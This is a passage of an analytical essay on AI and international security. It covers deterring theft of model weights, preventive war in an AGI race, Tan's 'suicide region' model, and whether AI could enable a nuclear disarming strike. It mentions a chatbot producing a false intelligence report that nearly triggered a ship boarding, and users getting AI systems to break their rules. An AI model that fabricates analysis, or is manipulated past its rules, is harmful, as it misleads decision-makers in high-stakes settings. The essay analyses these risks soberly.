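A state that deliberately attacks another in cyberspace can easily blame a mistake by its AI. If victims always accept this excuse, governments will disguise deliberate attacks as accidents, but if they never accept it, a faulty test could start a real conflict. A sensible middle course would be to judge a government by whether it then stops the intrusion, hands over the records and makes the developer pay for the damage. The victim would not have to prove intent, and its threat would become compellence,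 with a clear demand and a deadline. An attacking state could still comply and pretend to be sorry, but it would have to give up its access and some of its secrets.

Accidental intrusions also weaken reassurance, as the risk of an accidental launch does. The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up could help if both sides were willing to use it to admit mistakes.

### Declaring a response to attacks on AI companies

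AI companies are themselves valuable targets. A copy of a model's weights is enough to run the model, so a thief could acquire in hours a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. Sabotaging a data centre could delay a developer for months.

American policy only partly covers these risks. The first of the six pillars in the Trump administration's March 2026 national cyber strategy is shaping adversaries' behaviour, and Cyber Command continues to practise persistent engagement. The Biden administration's October 2024 memorandum on AI made protecting American AI from foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority". The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warned against rivals free-riding on American innovation. But Gekker and colleagues point out that the government has never made clear what it would do to a state that stole model weights or attacked AI infrastructure. Because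 private companies own most of these assets, a foreign government may reasonably conclude that the risk is acceptable.

In July 2026 they proposed a declared policy to fill this gap. It would have a detailed, mostly classified part to guide officials and a short public part that deliberately left the exact response vague. Independent researchers would first determine which kinds of response, such as sanctions or diplomatic measures, were proportionate to theft, sabotage, attacks on suppliers or coercion of staff. They would also identify gaps in the government's legal powers and study how rivals might react. Officials from the State Department, the Treasury, the Pentagon and other agencies would then have to agree on a policy, which no office is currently responsible for producing.

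Gekker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about attribution. They say the US government usually identifies the source of major cyber operations but has difficulty proving it publicly. A declared policy should therefore settle in advance how the government will act when the accused state denies responsibility. This seems right, since deciding early has little downside and the decision is much harder to make calmly during a crisis.

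The strongest objection to publicly naming AI systems as strategic assets, which proponents raise themselves, is that it could advertise both their value and their vulnerability. This is probably a minor worry for the leading companies, because foreign intelligence services already know how valuable their systems are. Credibility is a larger worry. Suppose stolen weights are worth $5 billion to a thief and an attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, for an expected gain of $1 billion. If the United States would identify and punish the thief in half of all attempts, the punishment has to cost the thief more than $2 billion to deter the theft. Sanctions on a few officials and front companies won't come near that. Punishment also can't recover the weights once a thief has copied them.

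Threats are more likely to deter sabotage than theft, for the same reasons that blackouts are easier to deter than espionage. Large-scale damage to a data centre would be obvious, and many countries would regard a forceful response as legitimate. But the United States would find it awkward to call such sabotage intolerable if it wanted to keep the option of sabotaging a rival's AI projects, as MAIM envisages. Denial is more promising against theft. The partitioned data centres that RAND has proposed would lower p whoever the thief was. At a p of 2 per cent, a tenth of the figure above, a punishment that cost the thief $200 million would be enough to deter the attempt.

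## Preemptive and preventive attack

A government that trusts neither its threats nor its defences may try to remove a danger by force. Preemption is an attack against an imminent danger, so a government can justify it by pointing to things its intelligence officers observe now, such as fuelled aircraft or troops moving up to a border. Prevention is aimed at a more distant danger, and justifying it requires a forecast of what a rival will be able to do, and will want to do, in several years.

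Preemption is also easier to justify in law than prevention. Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers accept force against an attack that is clearly imminent. They often cite Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, who wrote in 1841 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Few accept a preventive attack unless the UN Security Council has authorised it, so governments tend to call their preventive attacks preemptive. George W. Bush's administration broadened the word to include preventive attacks in its National Security Strategy of 2002, and in 2003 it invaded Iraq, citing weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had.

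By this standard, bombing a data centre to stop a rival from finishing a powerful AI model would be preventive, because training a model is not an attack. Cyberattacks are harder to classify because AI agents can start them without visible preparation, so a state that waits for proof that an attack is imminent may never get it.

### What past strikes achieved

Preventive strikes have mostly bought time, and experts often disagree about how much.

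| Attack | Was an enemy attack imminent? | Immediate result | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Egypt, June 1967 | Disputed | Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force within hours | About six years, until Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973 |
| Israel on Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | No | Israel wrecked the reactor before it started up | Iraq never rebuilt it, but expanded a secret enrichment programme that ran until 1991 |
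| Stuxnet on Iran's Natanz plant, 2009–10 | No | The malware broke about 1,000 centrifuges | Probably some months, perhaps a year or more |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | No | Bombs badly damaged the main enrichment sites | American estimates ran from a few months to two years |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, from February 2026 | Doubtful | American forces struck over 10,000 targets in four weeks | Too early to say |

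Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 is the usual example of preemption. Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai desert, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. But American intelligence did not expect Egypt to attack. Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that the Egyptian troop concentrations did not prove that Nasser was about to attack. "We must be honest with ourselves," he said. "We decided to attack him." Israel could not keep its reservists away from their jobs for months, so it had a reason to fight soon whatever Egypt intended.

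The Osirak raid was preventive, since the reactor was not yet running. The UN Security Council condemned it unanimously, with the United States voting in favour. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that Iraq's nuclear effort was drifting before 1981 and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to pursue a bomb in earnest. Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq might otherwise have had plutonium by the time it invaded Kuwait. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the raid, but ending the programme took a much larger war and years of inspections.

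In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. John F. Kennedy had an envoy sound out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action in July 1963, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that an attack would delay China by a few years at most and could miss some facilities, and that the United States could live with the change in the balance of power that a Chinese bomb would bring. China tested its first bomb that October. Less than eight years later Richard Nixon visited Beijing, which suggests that forecasts of a rival's hostility deserve some scepticism.

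Stuxnet made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while sending normal readings to the operators. Researchers and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted it. Iran replaced the broken machines, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing through 2010. Stuxnet did little physical damage compared with an air raid, but it carried much less risk of war. The 2015 nuclear agreement probably did more to restrain Iran's program, because it kept enrichment within agreed limits from January 2016 until Iran began breaching them in mid-2019, a year after the United States had left.

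Israel called its June 2025 attack on Iran preemptive. But three months earlier, the US director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days after the attack began. Donald Trump said US strikes had "completely and totally obliterated" the enrichment sites. Inspectors then lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for perhaps ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Within nine months, Israel and the United States attacked again, in a campaign aimed at much more than nuclear sites.

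An attack that delays a rival by a year or two might achieve much more in an AI race than against a nuclear programme that takes decades. At the pace of progress AISI has measured on cyber tasks, a state that lost a year could fall far behind. But it would keep its researchers and probably copies of its model weights, and could rebuild somewhere safer and more secret, as Iraq did with its nuclear programme.

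### When each side expects the other to strike

The two gunslingers shoot because of what Schelling called the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". The inequality used so far, in which an opponent attacks if pG − qC > S, can show how little of this fear is enough to start a war. Let f be the probability the opponent assigns to the defender attacking even if the opponent holds back. Suppose being hit first would lower the opponent's payoff by 200. S, the value of holding back, then falls from 10 to 10 − 200f. Threats that worked on an opponent who didn't fear attack fail once f passes a fairly low threshold.

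| The defender's policy | Value of attacking | Deterrence fails when f exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment: q = 0.7 | 60 − 56 = 4 | 3% |
| Denial: p = 0.4 | 40 − 40 = 0 | 5% |
| Both | 40 − 56 = −16 | 13% |

Now suppose the defender relies on denial, and the opponent sees a 3 per cent chance that the defender is aggressive. That alone is below 5 per cent, so the opponent would hold back. But if it also sees a 3 per cent chance that a peaceful defender will attack out of fear, f rises to about 6 per cent and the opponent attacks. A peaceful defender that understands this has more reason to be afraid, which raises f again.

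As with automated retaliation, a stronger threat can backfire. If the defender adds punishment to denial by buying fast missiles that could also destroy the opponent's forces on the ground, f might rise from 3 to 15 per cent. At that level, even punishment and denial together would not deter an attack.

Preemptive wars have been rare, which is some comfort. The political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three between 1816 and 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the 1967 war. Leaders often have political reasons to let the enemy fire first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, had good evidence that Egypt and Syria would attack within hours, but she refused to preempt, partly to keep American support. But Reiter's cases come from an era when armies took days or weeks to mobilise. A leader who expects AI agents to disable the country's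 air defences in the first minutes of an attack may feel unable to wait as Meir did.

### Why a rising state cannot bind itself

A state may attack preventively even when nobody fears an imminent attack. The political scientists James Fearon (in 1995) and Robert Powell (in 2006) attributed such attacks to what they called a commitment problem. War is destructive, so there is usually a bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. But if one side is getting stronger, it will later be able to demand a better bargain and cannot credibly promise not to, which gives the other side a reason to attack now.

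Suppose two countries share an income of 100 a year for eleven years. Country A has a 0.8 probability of winning a war today, but after the first year that probability falls permanently to 0.3. The winner takes all the remaining income, and a war costs each side 50.

- If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 1,100 − 50 = 830.
- If A waits, it gets at most the whole 100 this year. After that B need only offer what A could expect from fighting, which is 0.3 × 1,000 − 50 = 250. The total is 350.

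B could try to avoid the war by promising A 80 a year throughout. If B kept the promise, both would be better off: A would get 880, and B would get 220 instead of the 170 it would get from fighting now. But A knows that after a year B could take 750 of the remaining income instead of the agreed 200. A therefore fights, even though it has judged B's strength and aims correctly.

Better intelligence can reduce two states' fear of each other when that fear is mistaken, but it cannot solve a pure commitment problem. It might even make a preventive attack more likely by showing a declining state exactly how fast it is falling behind.

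Nuclear weapons change the calculation. If B can already retaliate with them and a war would cost A 2,000, fighting now is worth 880 − 2,000 = −1,120, and A does better to accept its decline. Fearon himself, writing in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), expects AGI to leave this mutual vulnerability in place. If so, even a state with a huge AI lead could not safely invade a nuclear rival, which gives the rival much less reason to attack first. (Whether AI could instead find and destroy a nuclear arsenal is a separate question.)

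### Preventive attack in a race to AGI

AGI could produce a sudden shift of power of this kind. Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether states might go to war to secure AGI's advantages or deny them to rivals. Their study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND released as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, assumes rapid technical progress and uses three scenarios to examine the politics.

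According to passages that Clark (2025) quotes in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, the risk depends on four variables: what kind of shift in power leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what drawbacks those measures would have, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes extreme demands that the rival makes once it is stronger. In the example above, the first variable is the fall from 0.8 to 0.3, and the fourth is A's belief that B will use its new strength.

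Burdette and Demelash judge the risk of attack highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be rapid, and that the first state's lead will last. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to risk an attack.

They conclude that war is unlikely, but more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than as an attempt to prevent one. A monopolist is a declining power if its rivals are about to catch up, and for a while it may have unusually good means of attack. A state without AGI has more to fear, but it would have to attack a stronger opponent that can retaliate, perhaps based on a guess about an unfinished project.

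The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 supports the view that preventive wars are unlikely. Some Americans called for an attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb, but Harry Truman's government never adopted the policy. But this is only one case, and many officials at the time expected the monopoly to last longer than it did.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that fear of an AGI-enabled disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. This makes it hard to advise governments. Clark observes that a well-informed government may prepare better for powerful AI, but the more seriously it takes the technology, the more reason it has to consider attacking. Keeping leaders ignorant would hardly be safer, because they could learn about a rival's progress suddenly, in the middle of a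 crisis.

Experts also disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close a rival is, so a quick and transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that racing makes everyone cut corners on safety and security. The disagreement depends partly on whether competitors would be transparent while racing, which seems doubtful because each would be showing the other what to copy or attack.

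Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres to make prevention less effective and more expensive. Rideout recommends much the same, and both proposals risk alarming a rival.

### Why a larger catastrophe might not stop a race

Nuclear deterrence restrains states more strongly as war becomes more destructive. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (first released in December 2025 as *The Suicide Region*), Tan (2026) argues that an AGI race lacks this restraint.

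Tan starts with a state considering a nuclear first strike. Let V be what the state would gain by disarming its enemy, x the chance that the strike succeeds, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the strike. Holding back keeps the peace, which Tan values at zero. Striking is worth more than that if

xV − (1 − x)D − I > 0, so V has to exceed (I + (1 − x)D)/x.

With D = 1,000 and I = 10, the prize needed to justify a strike is 110/0.9, or about 122, if the strike has a 90 per cent chance of success, and 910/0.1, or 9,100, if it has a 10 per cent chance. Doubling D raises these thresholds to about 233 and 18,100. A secure second-strike capability makes the threshold very large by keeping x, the chance of success, low.

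This restraint depends on peace being worth more than war. If the state expects to be attacked anyway, the value of waiting falls from zero to −100, and the threshold at a 90 per cent chance of success drops from 122 to 11. Mutual fear of attack can therefore cancel much of the protection that retaliation provides.

In Tan's AGI race, "preemption" means deploying your own AGI before the rival deploys its own, and nobody attacks anybody. Let y be the chance that the AGI is safe. If it is, the first to deploy gains V and the other side gets nothing. If it isn't, both suffer the catastrophe D. In the winner-takes-all case,

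- deploying first is worth yV − (1 − y)D − I, and
- coming second is worth −(1 − y)D.

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when they are compared. A state deploys once V exceeds I/y. If y is 0.1 and I is 10, that threshold is 100, however large D is. Deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds 9,100. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and a larger D widens it. At V = 1,000, for example, deploying is worth −810 and coming second is worth −900, so a rational state deploys even though it expects a terrible result.

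The conclusion depends on the assumption that if you wait, the rival will deploy anyway and be just as likely to cause a catastrophe. If r is the chance that the rival deploys when you hold back, coming second is worth −r(1 − y)D, and the threshold becomes (I + (1 − r)(1 − y)D)/y.

| Chance that the rival deploys if you wait | Prize needed to justify deploying |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100 |
| 90% | 1,000 |
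| 50% | 4,600 |
| 0% | 9,100 |

At r = 0, this is Tan's nuclear formula. So the AGI race differs from nuclear war in what happens when one side waits, and even a 10 per cent chance that the rival will also wait raises the threshold tenfold. A delay that made the rival's AGI safer would also raise the threshold. If waiting raised the chance that the rival's AGI is safe from 0.1 to 0.2, the threshold would rise from 100 to 1,100.

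Differences in safety can also have the opposite effect. If a state believes its own AGI has a 20 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 10 per cent, the threshold becomes (10 − 100)/0.2, which is negative, so the state would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep the rival from going first. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It gives the people most worried about catastrophe the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals.

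RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, reached a more hopeful result. As Tan describes it, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the paper models the choice before a race starts, whereas once a race is under way, the rival accelerates by default. The algebra can't establish this claim, because it is about how governments and companies behave. If each side could see that the other had paused, r would fall and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan expects monitoring to help while both sides are far from AGI, but warns that near the end of the race it could prompt the side that is behind to rush out an unsafe system.

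The model doesn't include an option to attack the rival. A state that was sure of coming second would face a payoff of −900, so it might accept heavy losses from an attack that could stop the leader. Proposals such as MAIM rely on the threat of such an attack.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

All these calculations depend on an estimate of what a rival has and intends, and AI can make a false estimate look reliable. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, as Lillis and Cohen revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

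Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the error happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command put information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Readers were used to trusting that format, and the report didn't disclose that a chatbot had done the analysis.

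The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials looked harder at the report only just before the operation and discovered the chatbot's mistake. They then called the operation off, as The Straits Times reported in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Nobody has publicly explained what made them check.

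One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". This may be an exaggeration, because China would still have had to decide to answer a boarding with force. All four sources are anonymous, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was commercial. Even so, the operation would have been preventive, because no attack was expected. Officials had prepared it during another war, relying on a single faulty document.

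Intelligence agencies made mistakes like this long before chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The dispute lasted for weeks, which gave diplomats time to arrange a search in a Saudi port. The search found no such ingredients and ended the dispute. In 2026 officials had to check the intelligence and catch the mistake before the boarding party set off.

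AI also lets analysts search far more ships, but searching many ships for a rare threat produces many false alarms. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear parts, and an AI system flags 99 per cent of the ships that carry them and 1 per cent of those that don't. Only about one flagged ship in a hundred would be carrying nuclear parts. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise that share to about one in two. Running the findings through the same AI system again would not, because it could repeat its mistake.

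Overlooking information can be as deadly as inventing it. In late February 2026, an American missile hit an Iranian school and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that the military had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that its computer systems did not share information, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Better software might have connected the note to the target list, so Lonergan's hope that AI will reduce misperception is reasonable, but only if someone checks the source of a claim before acting on it. Such checks may get harder because different parts of the US government use different AI tools under different safety standards, according to officials cited in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

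### Whether a leading state can promise restraint

The commitment problem would remain even if every intelligence report were accurate. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the ability. They call such an attack on a country's survival "trampling". They aim to protect the United States from a preventive war, and compare this aim to the Cold War decisions in which American planners gave up some ability to win a nuclear war in exchange for stability.

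They see two difficulties. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that powerful AI could make the United States so strong that today's promises and penalties would no longer matter to it. The second, the type shift problem, is that American intentions could change, either because new leaders take over or because power changes the existing ones.

These difficulties weaken most familiar ways of showing good faith. A public promise puts a country's reputation at stake, but a state that dominated the world might not need a good reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China. Spending money on reassurance doesn't distinguish peaceful governments from aggressive ones either, because an aggressive government would willingly spend just as much. It has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war, since it plans to exploit its advantage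 later.

Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures that the United States could start on soon:

- regular diplomacy, which would help rivals to notice if American aims were changing;
- written rules telling American AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty;
- closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI;
- stronger congressional control over first strikes and covert action.

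Each of these measures has gaps. Users can often get AI systems to break their rules, and rivals would have trouble verifying that the rules exist or that there is no secret system without them. Presidents have also found ways around Congress. The Trump administration maintained that it did not need congressional approval for the 2025 strikes on Iran. A 2014 bill defined a significant conflict as combat involving members of the armed forces for more than a week, so a quick attack by machines might not count. Tightening the rules for secret AI weapons could also alarm rivals by suggesting that such weapons were coming.

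Some of the more speculative ideas come closer to binding a future government. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it attacked. This would penalise an attack whether or not anyone cared about America's reputation. But the penalty may be small compared with what the United States could gain, and a dominant state could try to seize the chips back. "Active shields" would be weapons that could fire only in response to aggression. Their sensors would have to recognise aggression correctly, and rivals would have to believe that nobody could remove the restriction. A third idea is a system that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets if it detected an American first strike. As with the dead hand, a false alarm could trigger it.

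In Tan's model, a treaty that gave the second state part of the prize could remove the suicide region. With y = 0.1, D = 1,000 and I = 10, the second state's share would have to be about 49.7 per cent. But a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful by winning could refuse to hand over that share, just as country B could take 750 after promising to take 200.

These proposals therefore don't solve the commitment problem when everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, as Patell and Guest largely concede. Their case is much stronger when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival would lose 1,000 if the United States trampled it, but could remove that danger with a preventive attack in which it would lose 100. If American dominance is certain, the rival attacks unless it puts the chance of being trampled below 10 per cent. If it sees only a 50 per cent chance that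 AI can deliver such dominance, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get there first, it holds back as long as it puts the chance that a dominant United States would trample it below 40 per cent. A rival that currently puts that chance at 50 per cent would then need only a little reassurance.

The reassurance only has to last until the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself. The chips held abroad are therefore more useful than they first appear, provided the United States cannot recover them while it is still far ahead. Mazarr's proposal for mutual restraint could also help, because a promise that binds both sides is easier to defend at home than one that binds only the leader. But these measures get harder as a lead grows, so a government that wants its restraint to be believable has to start while it still has something to fear from its rivals.

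## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

Fearon expects nuclear weapons to keep protecting their owners, but they will do so only if enough of them would survive an attack. Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's entire arsenal a "splendid first strike", and no government has ever been confident enough of success to try one.

Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI could make a disarming strike on a nuclear state feasible by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to stop the enemy from firing its missiles as soon as sensors detect the attack (launch on warning). It would also have to destroy the enemy's missile silos, find and destroy its submarines and mobile launchers, and intercept any missiles it still managed to launch. Each task may be achievable on its own, but doing all of them within about half an hour, without a full rehearsal, is much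 harder.

### Why the strike has to be nearly perfect

Suppose the enemy has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the fate of one launcher doesn't affect the others, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 300, if the enemy has that many |
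|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 37% | 1 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 | 74% |

Raising the success rate from 99 to 99.9 per cent would cut the failure rate to a tenth. With the costs used earlier in Tan's first-strike formula, the prize needed to justify an attack would then fall to about a fifteenth of its previous size.

In practice, failures are often shared. Suppose the attacker's detection software works perfectly 99 times in 100, but the enemy fools it the other time and all 100 launchers escape. Each launcher still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying them all is now 99 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if the failures were independent. The average number of survivors is still one, but it now comes from a 1 per cent chance that all 100 survive and fire back.

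Shared failures therefore make complete success more likely and failure far worse. They are also the hardest failures to estimate, because an air force can test a missile a hundred times but can't test its software against a trick the enemy has kept secret. If the chance of a shared failure is 10 per cent, and each launcher otherwise has a 99.9 per cent chance of being destroyed, the probability of complete success is about 81 per cent, and in more than half of the remaining cases the enemy keeps its whole arsenal.

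How much a few surviving weapons matter is partly a political question. In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described two schools of thought. Most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would be no real victory, because the other 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. According to NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, some optimists think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small probability of retaliation is enough.

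Both schools can be right in different circumstances. In peacetime, the likely loss of even one city would deter almost any government from attempting a disarming strike. A government that believes a nuclear war is about to start anyway may care a great deal about the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, so an imperfect strike is most tempting in a crisis. But in a crisis the enemy also sends its submarines to sea and its mobile launchers out of their garrisons, which makes the strike harder.

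### Warning and command

A ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, the defender's sensors have to detect the launch and pass the information to the country's leaders, who must work out what is happening and send launch orders. Crews then have to fire the missiles, which need time to get clear of their silos. An attacker can succeed by delaying any one of these steps long enough.

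This task depends less on AI than the others do, as Pimpale acknowledges. A submarine close to the enemy's coast can already fire missiles on flattened trajectories that reach targets 3,000 km inland in about 10 minutes. In a 2006 analysis of an American strike on Russia, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press assumed that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to respond. An attack on the leaders would delay a response further, since transferring authority to a backup could take more than half an hour.

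AI could add to the delay through cyberattacks on sensors and communications. AISI's tests showed that an AI agent can break into a hardened corporate network for less than $200, so assuming that nuclear networks are safe would be rash. But American nuclear command relies on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and aircraft, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. An attacker would have to practise on a replica built from incomplete intelligence, because testing malware on the real network could look like the start of a war. Pimpale expects AI to confuse or delay warning systems, and thinks it is unlikely to hack them outright.

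Cutting communications doesn't necessarily prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country. Russia's Perimeter system serves a similar purpose.

Launch on warning is a cheap way to counter a surprise attack, but it is dangerous because a ballistic missile launched on a false alarm can't be recalled. One night in 1979 or 1980 (accounts differ), Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, received a call warning that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling President Carter when he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. American policy has therefore been to keep the option of launching on warning without relying on it. A 1981 directive was meant to leave Soviet planners with "strong uncertainty"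 about how the United States would respond, and in 1997 a White House official said the policy was to confirm detonations before launching. The uncertainty helps deterrence because an attacker can't count on the defender waiting.

### Silos

Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that nuclear arsenals had already become more vulnerable, largely because of better accuracy and sensors. Silos show the effect of accuracy most clearly, because their locations are known and only a very close explosion will destroy them. Lieber and Press's Belfer Center summary of their research, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, reports that an American submarine-launched warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017.

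One such warhead for each of 200 silos would leave about 20 silos intact. Two per silo would leave two on average, with a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. Three per silo would raise that chance to 82 per cent but use 600 warheads. In the past, attackers couldn't easily send several warheads at one silo, because a near miss could destroy or deflect the warheads that followed. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, explains that greater accuracy largely removes this problem. A warhead may still fail in flight, but one that arrives will hit its target, so the extra warheads are needed only in case others fail.

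The number of warheads still seriously limits a disarming strike. Lieber and Press's 2006 plan for a strike on Russia needed 2,890 warheads for 799 aimpoints, while the United States now deploys roughly 1,700. Greater accuracy would reduce the number required, and AI could help design better guidance.

Greater accuracy could also make a leader more willing to consider a nuclear strike, because fewer people might die. An accurate warhead can be much smaller, and exploding it high enough above the ground avoids most of the fallout. Pimpale estimates that very precise weapons could cut the death toll from millions to tens of thousands. However, the country under attack would have little reason to limit its response to the same scale.

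A defender can respond by building more silos, launching on warning, or moving its weapons where the enemy can't find them. Concealment has usually been the safest of these, so most of the debate about AI concerns submarines and mobile launchers.

### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies mainly hunt submarines by sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Each missile submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single submarine that escapes could ruin an otherwise successful strike.

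*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) cites a Chinese naval study of how well American sonar would detect Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait near Okinawa. A ship towing a sonar array would detect a slow submarine at 1 to 6 km, and fixed arrays on the seabed would do so at 5 to 63 km. The strait is 250 km wide and is one of the narrow passages where submarines should be easiest to detect.

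Searching the open ocean is much harder. Suppose 1,000 underwater drones move at 6 km/h and can each hear a submarine 3 km away on either side. Each drone covers 36 square kilometres an hour, so together they need about 12 days to cover 10 million square kilometres once. The submarine moves in the meantime and may enter water that the drones have already searched. If T is the time needed to cover the area once, the chance that a random search finds the submarine by time t is

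1 − e^(−t/T).

This gives 63 per cent after 12 days and 95 per cent after about 35. American submarines can hide in an area several times larger. The attacker must also keep following each submarine it finds until it has found all the others.

The example ignores false alarms, the problem AI is best suited to reduce. A search involves thousands or millions of decisions an hour about whether a faint signal is a submarine or noise. Making the software more sensitive catches more submarines but also produces more false alarms. In Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024), the naval analyst Sidharth Kaushal argues that submarine hunters have plenty of good sensors but more data than people can sort through. AI can improve the sorting, but it can't detect a submarine whose signal never reached a sensor.

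In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) similarly concludes that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. He examined technologies including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar (which listens without sending out pulses) improves detection, and that the gains are evolutionary.

Pimpale is more optimistic about satellites. He proposes a large constellation that would use radar to look for the wakes submarines leave on the surface, and lasers to look for the submarines themselves at depths of up to 200 metres. Stefanick's account of the physics raises difficulties with both methods:

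- Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a submarine that is shallow and fast. The chance drops sharply if the submarine goes deeper, slows down or has rough seas above it, and missile submarines on patrol are normally deep and slow.
- A laser satellite travels about 7 km a second, so it would have to fire some 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine three times as it passed. Clouds block the beam, and average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait is between 50 and nearly 80 per cent. Any other object about 10 metres across could also look like a submarine.

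Magnetic sensors typically have a range of about 1 km. The magnetic signal falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor with a range of 6 km, which some supporters of quantum sensors claim is possible, would have to detect a signal 216 times weaker. Magnetic decoys could also easily fool such a sensitive instrument.

Pimpale accepts that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily and that underwater drones would have to follow the submarines. But drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate over long distances without revealing themselves. They are more useful for guarding a small area near home. Russia and China keep their submarines in protected waters close to their coasts, where they can use drones, seabed sensors and aircraft against American forces hunting them. Russia has developed an underwater drone called Surrogat, with an advertised range of 1,400 km, that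 can imitate a submarine to mislead pursuers.

Chen's *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* reports a Chinese defence-industry study that suggests AI could make escape nearly impossible. Even a 5 per cent chance of survival would not be low enough for a disarming strike. If eight submarines were at sea and each had that chance independently, at least one would survive about a third of the time.

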